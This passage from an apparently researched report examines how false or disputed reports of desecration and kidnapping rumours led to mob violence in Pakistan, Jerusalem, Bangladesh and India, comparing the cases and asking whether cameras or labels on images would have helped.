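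Thornton pointed out that there was a major military base within 10 to 15 miles. In Lahore, where a crowd burned the US cultural centre, the American consul general thought security forces were under orders to give way rather than confront the mob. Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, was out on a bicycle ride, greeting the public. As in Hebron in 1929, the attackers went almost unopposed for hours.

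It is unclear how much the false report contributed to the attack, and the Middle East Institute says only that it "possibly" incited the mob. One student leader said that the attackers had believed rumours that American Jews were responsible for the mosque takeover. But Pakistanis had other reasons to be angry with the United States, which had cut off aid that year over a uranium enrichment plant. Many of the students also suspected American involvement in the 1977 coup against Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, whom Zia overthrew and later had hanged.

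There are also signs of organisation. A West European diplomat told Shlachter that thousands of people had arrived on state-owned buses, free of charge, though King remembered trucks from a market in Rawalpindi. Two American newspaper columnists, Anderson and Van Atta (1986), wrote in *Iran Helped in Burning U.S. Embassy* that CIA evidence pointed to Iranian agitators, but this was their interpretation, not a published CIA finding. Some people came to loot, and by the end no typewriters were left in the embassy and no bottles in the American Club.

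The best evidence that the report mattered is the timing. The attack on the Islamabad embassy came the day after the seizure in Mecca. By then the aid cut and Bhutto's execution were months old, and the hostage crisis had gone on for seventeen days without a similar attack there. Somebody may well have organised the transport, but the story about the mosque seems to have given many of the passengers a reason to go.

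The corrections came too late. Zia told the country that night that no Americans or Israelis had been involved in Mecca. A Saudi denial might have carried more weight with Pakistani Muslims than an American one, but the list of cables shows the American ambassador to Saudi Arabia asking a Saudi minister for one on 22 November, after the US embassy in Pakistan had burned. The following week Khomeini extended the charge to the Prophet's Mosque in Medina. By then, according to JTA's *State Department Says Khomeini is Lying About the U.S. and Israel*, both the Saudis and the Americans had denied the original story. On 2 December a crowd in Tripoli burned the US embassy in Libya over the same allegation.

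A denial also needed careful wording. According to the cables, American pilots were in Mecca during the siege. Their presence is not evidence of a plot, but claiming that no American had been near the city would have been false, and would have helped Khomeini if the pilots' presence had become known.

### The cornerstone of 1990 and the tunnel of 1996

The Temple Mount Faithful, a small Jewish group, wants to build a third Temple on the Haram al-Sharif / Temple Mount. It announced it would lay a cornerstone there during the festival of Sukkot in October 1990. Israeli police barred the group from entering the compound, and the High Court refused to overturn the ban.

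Muslims gathered in the compound on 8 October to stop the ceremony anyway. Accounts differ over whether stones or tear gas came first. The crowd threw stones, some of which landed among Jewish worshippers at the Western Wall, and Israeli border police opened fire with live ammunition. They killed 17 Palestinians. More than 150 Palestinians and more than 20 Israelis were injured. (Four days later the UN Security Council spoke of over twenty Palestinian dead, so early figures ran higher.)

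The group did have a plan and had publicised it, but the expectation that its members would get in was mistaken. The correction was true and came before anybody died. But for Palestinians, believing it meant relying on the Israeli police to keep the group out, in the third year of an uprising against Israeli rule. Somebody who didn't trust the police would have found it safer to turn up.

In September 1996 the disputed act did take place. On the night of 23 September, Israel opened a second entrance to the Western Wall Tunnel, on the Via Dolorosa, so that visitors could leave at the northern end. The tunnel starts near the open prayer area and follows the buried part of the Wall north, beneath houses in the Muslim Quarter. Benjamin Netanyahu, then in his first term as prime minister, had ordered the opening.

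Many Palestinians believed that the digging would undermine the foundations of al-Aqsa, perhaps deliberately. The tunnel runs along the outside of the compound's retaining wall, and the new exit was several hundred metres from the mosque building. These facts would have done little to reassure anyone who used "al-Aqsa" for the whole compound, as Jordan's foreign minister, Nasser Judeh, did in *Remarks to the Press With Jordanian Foreign Minister Nasser Judeh* (2015). By that definition, the tunnel was right up against al-Aqsa for most of its length. Others saw the exit as a land-grab in the Muslim Quarter, a concern that an engineering survey could not have resolved.

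The fighting lasted about four days and spread across the West Bank and Gaza. One count is 70 Palestinians and 17 Israeli soldiers killed, and another is 56 Palestinians and 14 Israelis. The death toll was much higher than in 1990, probably because the new Palestinian security forces had guns and exchanged fire with the Israeli army. The toll is not a measure of how many people believed the story about the foundations.

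### The cameras of 2015

In autumn 2015 another dispute over access to the compound grew into a wave of stabbings and shootings. According to Crisis Group, Israel reimposed age and gender limits on Muslim entry just before the Jewish New Year, although Netanyahu, by then prime minister again, had promised Jordan's King Abdullah he would avoid them. Palestinians saw this as a step towards dividing al-Aqsa between Muslim and Jewish worship, as Israel had divided the Ibrahimi Mosque in Hebron in 1994. Of the several reasons they gave for the violence, they cited the danger to al-Aqsa most often.

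On 24 October the US secretary of state, John Kerry, announced in Amman that Netanyahu had agreed to Abdullah's suggestion of 24-hour video coverage of the whole site. Kerry blamed "false perceptions" about the compound for fuelling the violence, and thought that "comprehensive visibility and transparency" could make a big difference. The idea is appealing because, if false beliefs about a place are causing the trouble, letting people see it could correct them.

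Israel and Jordan each expected the camera footage to show the other side at fault. Sawafta (2015), in *Israel Welcomes Al-Aqsa Monitoring, Palestinians Suspicious*, reported that Netanyahu told his cabinet the cameras would refute the claim that Israel was changing the arrangements at the site, and would show "where the provocations are really coming from". Jordan's prime minister, Abdullah Ensour, later said the aim was to document Israeli violations and share them with the world, according to The Jordan Times' *Jordan shelves Aqsa cams plan amid 'doubts' cast over move in Palestine*. Saeb Erekat, a senior Palestinian official, thought Netanyahu wanted cameras "to monitor and arrest our people".

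Erekat's fear had some basis. Cameras that could show whether a rumour was true would also record the faces of everybody who responded to it, and Netanyahu had said openly that they would help Israel thwart provocations before they happened. It's hard to see how the police could do that without identifying people.

The Waqf, the Jordanian-run Islamic body that administers the compound, tried to put up cameras straight after the announcement, but Israeli police stopped it. Israel wouldn't let the Waqf install them alone, and Jordan was reluctant to be seen installing them with Israel. The parties also disagreed about how to dig at the site to lay the cables. Abdullah tried to reassure Palestinian dignitaries by promising that only Jordan would see the feed. That answered the worry about arrests, but it would have left Israel relying on Jordan to say what the pictures showed.

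Fox News' *Jordan halts plan to install cameras at Jerusalem holy site* (2016) adds that Palestinians objected to an Israeli demand for cameras inside the mosque itself. By February 2016 the Waqf and Israel had agreed to film only the open plateau, and by late March the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, publicly supported the plan. This made little difference to the young Palestinians who led the protests. Fatah, Hamas and the leftist factions in East Jerusalem, which rarely act together, had jointly threatened to break any cameras. Jordan announced plans to install 55 cameras, and banners across the compound called on Palestinians to smash them, according to Ynetnews' *Jordan nixes security cameras project on Temple Mount*. On 18 April 2016 Ensour dropped the project, citing Palestinian objections.

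More basically, Crisis Group doubted that the footage would show who was breaking the Status Quo, even if everybody accepted the cameras. The Status Quo is the unwritten arrangement under which Muslims pray at the site, others visit, the Waqf administers it and Israel polices it, but Israel and Jordan don't agree on what it entails. If a camera filmed Israeli police barring young men at the gate during a Jewish holiday, Israel would call that security, Jordan would call it a violation, and the footage would be consistent with both.

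Cameras would have been much more useful against an invented event than in the earlier cases, provided that viewers trusted whoever ran the feed. Footage from 1969 might have shown Rohan at the pulpit, but not that nobody had sent him. In 1990, people feared a ceremony that hadn't happened yet, so there was nothing to film. In 1996, a live picture of an intact mosque would not have shown the condition of its foundations.

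The compound became calmer that winter without any cameras. Crisis Group reports that by April 2016 it had gone six months without a stone-throwing incident. Israel had kept its politicians out, limited religious Jewish visitors to 60 a day, and stopped imposing age limits on Muslims, a change Palestinians could check by going to the gate. But Israel had also detained the leaders of the youth protests and stepped up ID checks and body searches in the Old City, so better-kept promises don't fully explain the calm.

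Cameras came up again in July 2017, after gunmen killed two Israeli policemen at the site and Israel put metal detectors at the entrances. Muslims refused to walk through them and prayed in the street. DW's *Israel changes tack on Temple Mount security* relayed local reports that the government was considering replacing the detectors with facial recognition cameras at the entrance.

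## How have false reports of desecration led to attacks in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan?

In most of the South Asian cases, the offensive item was real, such as a picture on a phone, a Quran on an idol's knee, or pages of scripture in a lane, but the claim about who had put it there was false. Crowds then burned the temples, churches and houses of whichever minority they blamed. A photograph can show whether a mosque is still standing, but it would have helped less in these cases because it could not show who was responsible.

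All seven reports discussed here concerned an offence against Islam, partly because of the choice of cases. Hindu crowds in India, for example, have killed Muslims over reports of cow slaughter.

### False news of a demolition, 1990

The Babri mosque stood in Ayodhya, in northern India, on ground many Hindus believe is the birthplace of the god Rama. On 30 October 1990 Hindu activists broke through police lines, climbed the domes and damaged the building. Newspapers in neighbouring Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim, reported that the mosque had been demolished, but it stood until a crowd pulled it down on 6 December 1992.

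Crowds in Dhaka, Chittagong and other Bangladeshi cities attacked Hindu shops, temples and homes. A chronology hosted by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, records that police stopped protesters from burning temples in old Dhaka and that the authorities imposed a curfew. It cites a US State Department report that found no confirmed Hindu deaths. The head of one Islamist party protested against the assault on the mosque but warned that Islam forbids harming Hindus in Bangladesh or their property.

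It's hard to tell how much the exaggeration contributed to the riots. The State Department linked them to the actual assault, and people angry about a demolished mosque would probably have been angry about a stormed one too. The false report described something a large movement openly wanted to do and later did, which must have made the next such report easier to believe.

### Forged posts in Ramu and Nasirnagar

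Ramu is a town in south-eastern Bangladesh with an old Buddhist community. On the evening of 29 September 2012, people crowded into a phone repair shop there to look at a Facebook page they believed belonged to Uttam Kumar Barua, a Buddhist deed writer's assistant. The page showed a picture insulting the Quran.

Manik had experts examine the page for *A devil's design*, an investigation in the Dhaka newspaper The Daily Star, and concluded that it was a forged screenshot. Somebody had pasted the address of an anti-Islam page into the browser's address bar and faked the line saying that this page had shared the picture with Uttam and 26 others. People who didn't know Facebook mistook the files on the shop's computer for Uttam's real page, and the offensive picture spread from phone to phone by Bluetooth.

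The shop's owner told Manik that he and a student friend had only saved the images as proof, and that Uttam's account disappeared soon afterwards. Manik found the disappearance suspicious because only the account holder can deactivate an account. But Uttam had a good reason to deactivate his. According to The Business Standard's *Ramu violence* (2019), somebody ran to his door at about eight that evening to warn him of a mob. He went out, phoned his wife 15 minutes later to tell her to leave the house, and never contacted her again.

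The first procession set off at about nine. Overnight, attackers destroyed 12 Buddhist temples and more than 50 houses in Ramu. The Daily Star's *Ramu Mayhem* (2019) counts 19 temples and over 100 houses across Ramu and nearby areas.

Accounts differ on the politics of those who led the crowd. Manik noted that the student in the shop had belonged to the student wing of the Islamist Jamaat-e-Islami. Odhikar's *The simultaneous destruction of Buddhist and Hindu temples* (2012), a Bangladeshi rights group's fact-finding report, describes local figures from the then-ruling Awami League leading or joining the processions. Both accounts may be right. In The Daily Star's *In Ramu, kerosene was supplied by one party, trucks by another* (2025), the lawyer Jyotirmoy Barua says that activists from mainstream parties took part in almost every such attack he has investigated. He also describes videos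 in which attackers walk past police officers to set fire to temples.

A government committee concluded that somebody had planned the Ramu attack at least ten days ahead. The Daily Star's *Ramu attack was well-planned* lists the four phases the committee described: stirring up religious feeling, gathering people quickly, provoking them, and attacking. The committee named 205 people as involved but couldn't say who made the plan or where.

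The claim of ten days' preparation is the weakest part of this finding. The committee reasoned that somebody had tagged Uttam in the picture on 18 September and that the planners had been preparing since then. But a gap of eleven days would also fit a picture that nobody noticed until the 29th. Manik also found that somebody had forged the line carrying the date of 18 September. If the committee took its date from that line, it had no basis for the ten days. The weapons are better evidence of preparation. A crowd can find petrol and old tyres in any town at night, but the committee also listed gunpowder, which is harder to get.

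Four years later, in Nasirnagar in eastern Bangladesh, the picture itself was forged. On 28 October 2016, an image combining the Hindu god Shiva with the Kaaba, the building in Mecca that Muslims face when they pray, appeared on the Facebook page of Rasraj Das, a Hindu fisherman. The Daily Star's *How attacks carried out* reconstructs the next two days from interviews with more than a dozen witnesses.

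Jahangir Alam ran an internet café and photo studio in the bazaar near Rasraj's village. At about one o'clock on the 29th he was showing people the picture, sending it to their phones and telling them that Rasraj deserved punishment. He and about 40 others found Rasraj, beat him and took him to the bazaar, where police detained him. Jahangir then printed several hundred copies and had an employee denounce Rasraj over a hired loudspeaker. His group travelled the 13 kilometres to Nasirnagar, burned tyres to attract attention, handed out the copies and called people to a rally the next day.

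On 30 October two Islamist groups held rallies in the town, and hired trucks brought in more people. Speakers demanded Rasraj's execution, even though he had already been in custody for most of a day. From about noon, attackers vandalised more than 100 Hindu houses and 17 temples, by The Daily Star's count. Other counts of the temples range from five to 15, and one count of the houses is over 300.

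Accounts of the picture's origin differ. Dhaka Tribune (2016) reported that it came from a profile called "Washim Bd". Global Voices (2016), an international citizen-media site, named a different profile and said Islamist student activists ran it. Police investigators later found that someone had edited the picture on Jahangir's computer, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had uploaded it from there.

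Jahangir confessed to his part and said the local council chairman, an Awami League politician, had instructed him. Two police inquiries blamed a feud within the party, according to The Daily Star's *Nasirnagar FB Post*. On this theory, one faction wanted to damage the local MP, who depended on Hindu votes. Party sources accused politicians of ordering the trouble, which those politicians denied. The district administration's own inquiry found no link to the feud and cleared the administration of negligence, but the police reports criticised both the area's chief civil servant and the head of its police station.

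Among these cases, this is the closest forerunner of a synthetic image. The picture was itself an insult, whether or not people believed that an image of Shiva had really appeared at the Kaaba. A label saying "digitally altered" would only have confirmed that somebody had made it on purpose. The accusation depended on people believing that Rasraj had posted it. A reliable record of which computer had produced the file might have helped him, but Jahangir's printed copies would not have included one.

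The forgery that mattered in Ramu was a fake web page, so a filter that blocked only images of ruined temples and mosques would have missed it.

### Planted scripture in Cumilla and Jaranwala

In October 2021, Hindus in Cumilla, another city in eastern Bangladesh, set up temporary shrines called mandaps for the festival of Durga Puja. The supervisor of one mandap left at 2.30 a.m. on 13 October, and by 7 a.m. somebody had put a Quran on an idol there.

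The Daily Star's *Cumilla mayhem* gives a timeline of the morning. At about 7am a man dialled the emergency number, and the head of the local police station arrived alone and in plain clothes. Soon afterwards another man, Foyez Ahmed, streamed a 56-second video on Facebook from the mandap, urging people to wake up and protest. Hundreds had gathered by 9am. Senior officials arrived with 40 to 50 policemen between 10 and 10.30am and, together with several imams, tried to calm the crowd. People began throwing stones at about 11am.

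The police knew of the report, and had an officer at the shrine, for nearly four hours before the attack. The district police chief insisted he had enough forces. From noon, processions from at least ten outlying areas marched into the city and attacked more temples and mandaps. Residents near the first shrine said the attackers were mostly teenagers from elsewhere.

That evening the violence reached Hajiganj, in a neighbouring district. The Daily Star's *Hajiganj mayhem began with Facebook post like previous incidents of communal violence* reports that police there had already found a boy's post about the Quran, told him off and watched him delete it. Other people had posted similar things, and a procession set off anyway. When the crowd attacked a mandap and stoned the police, officers opened fire. Five people died, including a 14-year-old boy whose father had seen him on Facebook shortly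 before a friend came to fetch him.

Human Rights Watch (2021) reported at least seven deaths and more than 100 injuries across Bangladesh. It dates the first attack to 15 October, but local reporters put it on the 13th. The government shut down mobile internet and sent paramilitary forces to more than 35 districts. *Probes at final stages, say cops* (The Financial Express, 2022) gives a later count of at least eight dead, five of them Muslim rioters whom police had shot. The death toll therefore depended heavily on how the police responded, and is a poor measure of how many people believed the report.

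The video was real and showed an actual Quran on the idol. But The Daily Star's *Man gets 16 months in jail for placing the Holy Quran* (2023) reports that a Muslim man, Iqbal Hossain, admitted in court that he had put it there. Police arrested him on 21 October, eight days after the first attack, so the correction came too late to protect anyone that week.

Iqbal's motive is less clear. In Dhaka Tribune's *Iqbal 'admits' to placing Holy Quran at Puja venue*, his family calls him mentally unstable and suggests that somebody used him. The police chief said Foyez had admitted streaming the scene to incite communal tension. That claim deserves some caution because it is a police account of what a man said in custody.

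Hindus in Bangladesh were also attacked between these episodes. Human Rights Watch cites a Bangladeshi group that had counted at least 3,679 attacks on Hindus since January 2013. That is more than one a day, too many for most of them to have been set off by a well-known post.

In Jaranwala, a city in the Pakistani province of Punjab, pages of a Quran were planted for personal reasons outside the home of two Christian brothers. After people found the pages on 16 August 2023, mosques announced a desecration over their loudspeakers, and a crowd that Dawn (2024) puts at about 5,000 burned churches and Christian homes. Residents fled in time, so nobody died.

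Ahmad (2025), in *Some freer than others*, quotes a confidential report by the Special Branch, the police intelligence unit, that is unusually frank about the police. Officers heard about the pages at 5 a.m. and did nothing until 8. The Special Branch recommended tear gas, but officers didn't fire any until 6.45 p.m., when much of the damage was already done. The violence then subsided quickly. A woman who lived opposite one church said the police had told her street to leave because they couldn't control the mob.

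The Special Branch counted about 1,500 members of Tehreek-i-Labbaik Pakistan (TLP), a hard-line Islamist party, in the crowd, 500 members of another religious group and 500 people with no known affiliation. It alleged that one man used a mosque loudspeaker to call for the demolition of churches, and that a TLP candidate for the provincial assembly led workers who burned homes. Its total of about 2,500 is half of Dawn's figure of 5,000, though the two may describe different times of day.

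The provincial police chief first blamed the pages on an enemy country's spy agency and repeatedly alluded to India, Dawn reported. The following month, police said that a Christian man, Pervez Kodu, had planted them to frame one of the brothers, whom he suspected of having an affair with his wife. Kodu had first hired a contract killer, who failed, a local police superintendent said in The Express Tribune's *Jealous husband plotted Jaranwala desecration*.

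The court rulings supported the second explanation more than the first, but only in part. An anti-terrorism court acquitted the brothers in March 2024. In April 2025 it sentenced Kodu to death for blasphemy but acquitted his two co-accused, giving them the benefit of the doubt, according to Dawn's *Jaranwala riots case* (2025). Police had earlier said that all three men confessed, so the acquittals are a reason to treat those confessions with caution. Pakistan's Supreme Court also rejected a police report on the riots and criticised officers' apparent reluctance to identify the culprits.

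Accounts of the damage also differ. Gulf News' *Mob attacks on churches and homes in Pakistan* (2023) reports damage to at least 17 churches and nearly 100 homes. In Ahmad's article, the district's chief administrator counts 84 buildings, including 22 churches, while a campaigner for minority rights counts 26 churches and 148 homes. The Special Branch's survey listed identical belongings for three houses but valued the losses at 556,000, 3,140,000 and 706,000 rupees.

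The false accusations in Cumilla and Jaranwala relied on planted books, so no forged picture was needed. A planted book is more convincing than a fake photograph because a sceptic who goes to check will find it. The best defence would have been a good reason to doubt that the apparent culprits were responsible. Few Hindus would provoke a riot at their own shrine during a festival, and a Muslim neighbour in Cumilla made this point to reporters. Police in Jaranwala also had doubts early on, but in both places these doubts reached too few people before the attack.

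### Real acts in Sambhal and Nagpur

The two Indian cases are more like the Jerusalem tunnel of 1996, because people could see that something was going on. In November 2024 a court ordered a survey of the Shahi Jama Masjid, a sixteenth-century mosque in Sambhal, in northern India. A Hindu lawyer had petitioned the court, claiming that the Mughal emperor Babur had destroyed a temple on the site in 1529.

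Officials told ABC News that nearly 1,000 Muslims gathered on 24 November to stop a team from surveying a mosque (*4 killed after a survey of a mosque sparks clashes*). Police said protesters threw stones and officers responded with tear gas and "minor force", but videos on social media showed police using firearms. Four people died, and the survey went ahead as planned.

People outside the mosque reportedly believed, wrongly, that the surveyors had started to dig. The head of the mosque's committee said afterwards that officials had drained the tank used for washing before prayer so they could measure it, and that the crowd took the water as a sign of excavation. If so, the belief may have made the crowd angrier, but people had already gathered to oppose the survey itself. They also knew that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had inaugurated a Hindu temple in Ayodhya earlier that year, on the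 site of the Babri mosque.

On 17 March 2025, Hindu nationalist groups in Nagpur, in central India, demonstrated for the removal of the tomb of Aurangzeb, a Mughal emperor whom they blame for destroying temples. They burned an effigy of the tomb wrapped in green cloth. Reports spread that the cloth carried verses from the Quran, and that evening Muslim crowds clashed with police and burned vehicles. Dozens of people were hurt, many of them police officers, and one man later died of his injuries.

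The state's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, told the assembly the next day that the story about the verses was a rumour and that the violence looked planned. The organisers also denied burning any scripture. Fadnavis belongs to the same Hindu nationalist movement as the demonstrators, so many Muslims had little reason to trust his account. Police opened a case against the organisers for hurting religious feelings and arrested alleged rioters. Even someone who accepted that there were no verses could still have found the burning insulting, because green cloth of this kind often covers Muslim graves.

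### What happened to the people blamed

The accused have suffered greatly, although courts have not convicted any of the people whom crowds first blamed in Ramu, Nasirnagar or Jaranwala, and the man who confessed in Cumilla was not a Hindu.

The government's investigators in Ramu couldn't decide whether Uttam had tagged the picture himself, somebody had hacked his account, or the account was fake. Police still charged him, though he was missing. According to The Daily Star's *Victim of lie, victim of law*, officials then began proceedings to confiscate his family's movable property, and even some fellow Buddhists blamed the family for the attack.

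Rasraj Das spent more than two months in jail, where he says the authorities held him in a condemned cell for his own safety. Amnesty International's *Unlawfully Detained Hindu Fisherman Out on Bail* (2017) notes that the district police and the National Human Rights Commission each reported that he did not post the image. Forensic examiners found no trace of it on his phone, memory card or Facebook profile. But police charged him again in December 2021, under the Digital Security Act.

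The inspector who brought that charge disputes the usual reading of the evidence. In The Daily Star's *Nasirnagar mayhem*, he says the forensic department found that Rasraj had deleted the photograph from his Facebook page. In *Nine Years After Nasirnagar* (Datta, 2025), he says Rasraj posted the picture, apologised and then deleted it.

An apology appeared on the page before the attack. Dhaka Tribune reported that Rasraj wrote it after friends told him about the picture, and that he said somebody had hacked his account. After his release he said instead that a cousin had set up the profile, that he never used it, and that he had been away fishing. These versions don't fit together well. But a frightened man, or a relative trying to protect him, might well delete such a picture and apologise for it without having posted it, so the deletion is weak evidence of guilt.

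The attackers have mostly done better. In 2025 Jyotirmoy Barua said that investigations in most of the 19 Ramu cases were still incomplete, and that a judicial inquiry's report remained locked in a trunk for fear of putting people at risk. One of the eight Nasirnagar cases has produced a verdict, with four-year sentences for 13 people. (Datta dates it to March 2024, but the article's own source had reported it by October 2023, so March 2023 is more likely.)

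A year after the riots in Jaranwala, police figures obtained by Amnesty listed 5,213 accused people and 380 arrests, according to ABC News' *Most suspects in 2023 anti-Christian rampage in Pakistan still at large*. The first conviction for the violence itself came in July 2026. Crossmap News' *Judge sentences Muslim to prison for Jaranwala attacks on churches* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced one man to ten years in prison and acquitted 13 others. The convicted man was a crane driver who had demolished a church, according to Spirit FM's *Pakistan court hands rare prison sentence over anti-Christian riots*.

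### The cases compared

The delays in the table are counted from when people nearby began passing on the report, because the date of the original post is often uncertain.

| Case | Report and medium | What was false or disputed | Delay before violence | Who gathered the crowd | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 1990 | Newspapers: the Babri mosque in India has been demolished | Activists had stormed and damaged it, but it stood until 1992 | About a day | Unclear | Temples, shops and homes in several cities; no confirmed Hindu deaths |
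| Ramu, 2012 | Screenshot of a Buddhist's Facebook page, shown in a shop; picture shared by Bluetooth | Forged, according to Manik; official investigators could not say who had tagged the picture | A few hours | Local politicians, according to Odhikar; unknown planners, according to the government committee | 12 temples and over 50 houses in Ramu; no deaths reported |
| Nasirnagar, 2016 | Doctored picture of Shiva and the Kaaba; Facebook, phones, printed copies, loudspeakers | Two official reports cleared the man blamed; a later inspector disagrees | About a day | A café owner, local politicians and two Islamist rallies; the politicians' role is disputed | Over 100 houses and about 15 temples; no deaths reported |
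| Cumilla, 2021 | Facebook video of a Quran on a Hindu idol | Real video, but a Muslim man admitted placing the book | Four hours | Unclear; groups of young men, many from outside the area | At least seven or eight dead nationwide, most of them shot by police |
| Jaranwala, 2023 | Quran pages outside a Christian home; mosque loudspeakers | Police say a rival planted them; a court acquitted the brothers blamed | Hours | TLP members and others, according to the Special Branch | 17 to 26 churches and 80 to 148 homes; no deaths |
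| Sambhal, 2024 | Belief at the scene that surveyors were digging under a mosque | The survey was real; the mosque committee's head said people misread the draining of a tank | Same morning | Protesters opposed to the survey | Four dead in early reports |
| Nagpur, 2025 | Word that demonstrators had burned cloth bearing Quranic verses | The burning was real; the chief minister and the organisers denied that there were verses | Same day | Disputed; the chief minister said the violence looked planned | One dead, dozens injured |

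## What did messaging apps change in the Indian lynchings?

Most of the mob killings that Indian officials linked to WhatsApp in 2017 and 2018 followed rumours of child kidnapping, not desecration. They are still relevant to holy places because the rumours often spread as alarming videos in private groups of friends and relatives, where outsiders couldn't see or answer them. A faked video of a burning temple would probably spread the same way.

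IndiaSpend, a data journalism organisation, reviewed English-language news reports and counted 69 mob attacks over child-lifting rumours, with 33 deaths, between January 2017 and early July 2018. Business Standard's *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018) reports that 61 of the attacks happened in 2018 and that IndiaSpend found only one case from before 2017. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India*, which covers false rumours more generally, reports 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years.

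It is less clear how many of these attacks began with WhatsApp. IndiaSpend attributed 77% of them to false news on social media, but the news reports mentioned WhatsApp in only 28%. Some reporters may have written "social media" when they meant WhatsApp. Religion doesn't seem to explain most of the killings. Of the 33 people killed, 14 were Hindu and three were Muslim, and the reports didn't give the religion of the other 16. The victims were often strangers passing through.

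### Rainpada, 1 July 2018

On a Sunday morning in July 2018, a crowd beat five visitors to death in Rainpada, an Adivasi (indigenous) farming hamlet of about a thousand people in Dhule district, in western India. The victims were Raju, Dadarao and Bharat Bhonsle, Bharat Malve and Agnu Ingole. They belonged to the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi, a nomadic community that traditionally lives by begging. Relatives told the Indian news site Scroll.in that the community reports to the police whenever it enters a new place, and that Ingole had his identity papers with him.

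Videos about kidnappers had been going round the district for months. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* describes one that showed rows of dead children while a man warned in Hindi of strangers who stole organs. He said that anyone who didn't share the video was "not his mother's son". The photograph was real, but the children had died in a chemical attack in Syria, which the Pulitzer Center identifies as the one on Ghouta in August 2013. Another video showed a woman in a burqa leading a child away by the arm.

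According to Frontline's *Killer message*, a Marathi television channel posted a more local warning two days before the killings. The clip was about men in traditional clothes who had supposedly tried to abduct an infant near Sakre, the site of the nearest police station. That description fitted five men in nomads' dress much better than a story about organ thieves in another state.

The rumours also reached people in the area who didn't have smartphones. Students and labourers who had moved to towns forwarded the videos to WhatsApp groups in their home villages. Some groups included the head of the village council and members of prominent families, and the rumours then spread by word of mouth. One student who explained this to BuzzFeed News said he hadn't believed them. A farmer told Scroll.in that local television channels had broadcast a warning about kidnappers and later reported that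 the story was fake, but that many people might have missed the correction. He added that news of beatings elsewhere made the rumour more convincing, because people assumed nobody would beat a stranger for no reason.

The five men got off a bus at about nine. One of them gave a biscuit to a young girl, and a 22-year-old student stopped them and questioned them, according to the district's police chief. By about 9.30 a crowd was beating them. They tried to hide in a stream, but the crowd dragged them out and chased them to Rainpada. A few bystanders pushed them into the village council office and locked the door. More men kept arriving from neighbouring villages, some on motorbikes, until the crowd broke in and killed all five.

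The police set out just after 11 and took almost an hour to arrive, according to the Pulitzer Center. Vishwas Gangurde, a mason who had tried to protect the men, told Scroll.in that only five or six officers came, nearly two hours after he called them. He said the victims were still alive then, but according to other accounts they were already dead. He put the crowd at 2,000, while police and people from nearby villages estimated between 200 and 400.

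WhatsApp seems to have mattered more in the weeks before the attack than on the morning it happened. The trigger was a biscuit, which people interpreted in light of videos they had already seen or heard about. Bystanders posted footage of the beating to WhatsApp groups during the attack, which may have brought in more attackers, but phone calls to the next village could have done the same.

The behaviour of other residents is better evidence that the videos motivated the killers than the statements of defence lawyers and police. In a hamlet six miles away, people had stopped going to the fields because they were afraid to leave their children at home, and some had stopped sending them to school. Defence lawyers told BuzzFeed News that their clients sincerely took the men for kidnappers, but they had an interest in saying so. The police chief pointed out that 26 of the 28 people arrested were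 aged 20 to 25 and used WhatsApp, but many young men in the area who used it attacked nobody.

A court eventually sentenced seven men to life imprisonment. Modak, a reporter for the Indian Express, quotes the judge as saying that disinformation on social media can spread "like a tornado".

### The safety film from Karachi

One of the best-known kidnapping videos in India began as an advertisement against kidnapping. *Pakistani Ad Agency Behind Child Kidnapping Video Breaks Its Silence* (Rebelo, 2018) reports that the agency Spectrum Y&R made it in 2016 for Roshni Helpline, a charity for missing children in Karachi. The video looks like security-camera footage. Two men on a motorbike snatch a small boy from the street, then ride back and return him, and one holds up a sign that reads, "It takes only a moment to kidnap a ..."

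Somebody had cut the film so that it ended before the men came back. The News Minute, an Indian news site, reported that the original ran for 58 seconds and the version circulating in southern India for 28. The messages sent with the shorter version said the abduction had happened in Bangalore.

The scene was staged, but the camera had really recorded it, so software that looks for altered pixels would probably have found nothing wrong. The makers explained what the film was in a sign at the end, so a single cut removed the explanation. A label across every frame would have been harder to remove, and the same applies to synthetic video.

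BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found the full film the clip was cut from and published an explanation in May 2017, but the clip was still spreading in June 2018. People who received it from a relative had little reason to look for a correction, even though one was available.

The BBC estimates that mobs killed ten people after this clip went viral. The Hindu's claim that the film led to the deaths in Rainpada is doubtful, because the police officer it quotes was describing videos that people had seen in Malegaon. Malegaon is a town in the next district, where police rescued a family of five from another mob within a day of the Rainpada killings. The reporters who went to Rainpada heard about the Syrian photograph, pictures of opened bodies and the television clip. Most people had probably seen several of these, so it is hard to attribute a death to any one video.

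### Dadri, where a loudspeaker was enough

In 2015 a crowd in Bisara, a village near Dadri in northern India, killed a Muslim man over a report from a temple loudspeaker that somebody had slaughtered a cow. This case is closer to desecration, since many Hindus hold cows sacred.

Reuters' *Meat and murder in India* describes a village of 400 landowning Hindu families and 35 Muslim ones, with no history of communal clashes. The Quint, an Indian news site, reports that rumours of cow slaughter had been circulating since 16 September. At 10.30 pm on 28 September, a priest announced over the loudspeaker that a carcass had been found near an electricity transformer. Residents disagreed about whether he named Mohammad Akhlaq as the culprit. Within minutes, a mob was at Akhlaq's house. They found meat in his refrigerator, beat him to death and injured his son.

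The priest said two young men had forced him to make the announcement. India's National Commission for Minorities, a government body, concluded that somebody had planned the attack. DW's *India mob murder over beef 'premeditated'* (2015) reports that the commission reached this conclusion mainly because the crowd gathered within minutes, at an hour when most villagers claimed to have been asleep. The Hindu quotes more cautious wording from the commission's report, that this "seems to point to" planning.

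The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. People who had joined the mob had a good reason to say they were in bed, and after twelve days of rumours some men may have been ready to act without anybody organising them. The order of events is also disputed. The Wire, writing ten years later, says that Akhlaq was already dead when the loudspeaker announcement came, in which case the announcement can't have triggered the killing.

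A decade after the killing, the trial had not finished. Bar and Bench's *Akhlaq lynching case* reports that the state government asked to withdraw the charges, and that in December 2025 a judge refused and ordered daily hearings.

WhatsApp carried the same few videos across much of India. A loudspeaker is probably faster within one village, because nobody has to be looking at a phone, but people in the next district can't hear it, and it can't show them a picture. The videos named no culprit, so almost any stranger could be suspected. The BBC found deaths in 12 states. A false report of a wrecked shrine could lead to violence in a similar way if people far from the site took revenge on whichever minority lived near them, as newspaper readers in Bangladesh did in 1990.

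### Prejudice or inexperience?

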